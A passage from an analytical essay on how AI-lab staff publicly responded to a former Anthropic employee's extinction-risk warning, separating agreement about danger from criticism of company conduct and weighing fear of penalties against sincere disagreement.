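These motives matter most for interpreting the end of the sequence, where they weaken the idea that dissent rose from junior staff to the top. At OpenAI, the chief scientist spoke first, and the chief executive had endorsed his essay before Coxon posted anything. The motives can't explain why Hubinger and Marks spoke on the Tuesday night.

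### Agreement about danger, not about conduct

Coxon made several claims at once, and his colleagues did not accept them all.

| Coxon's claim | Current staff who publicly agreed |
|---|---|
| Insiders believe AI could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks; Thomas said staff were truly scared |
| The labs continue because they think they are in a race | Marks, who also blamed commercial incentives |
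| AI development should slow down | Pachocki, Amodei and Altman |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Nobody in the main reports |

Press coverage often treated these claims as one. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that Hubinger had confirmed Coxon's posts, but he confirmed only the belief that AI could kill everyone. He took a different view of Anthropic's conduct, writing that the company "is trying its best". Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, which left unclear where they disagreed.

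Pachocki came closest to the harsher claim when he wrote that labs could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, but he was warning about the near future. Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As a board member whose role is to oversee the company, he did not face the risks of an ordinary employee. David Robinson, who argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should operate like nuclear plants, had already quit OpenAI's safety team, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

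Fear could produce this pattern. A researcher might agree with all four claims and value being honest about each at 4. If the penalty for saying that AI is dangerous is only 3, because her chief executive also says it, she speaks even if nobody else does. If the penalty for calling her employer irresponsible is 10, she waits until 60% of her colleagues have said it. Until then, the public would hear her agree with Coxon about the danger and conclude that she disagreed with him about the company.

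Sincere disagreement would look the same. Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can also think the chance would be 12% without Anthropic, and so see working there as the responsible choice.

Private remarks could settle the question, but the ones that have reached the press are not specific enough. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reported that Coxon told the BBC staff at the labs were "genuinely frightened", but that remark is again about the danger. The Anthropic employee who wrote that everyone had been saying the same thing may have meant that AI could kill people, that the race should slow down, or that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.
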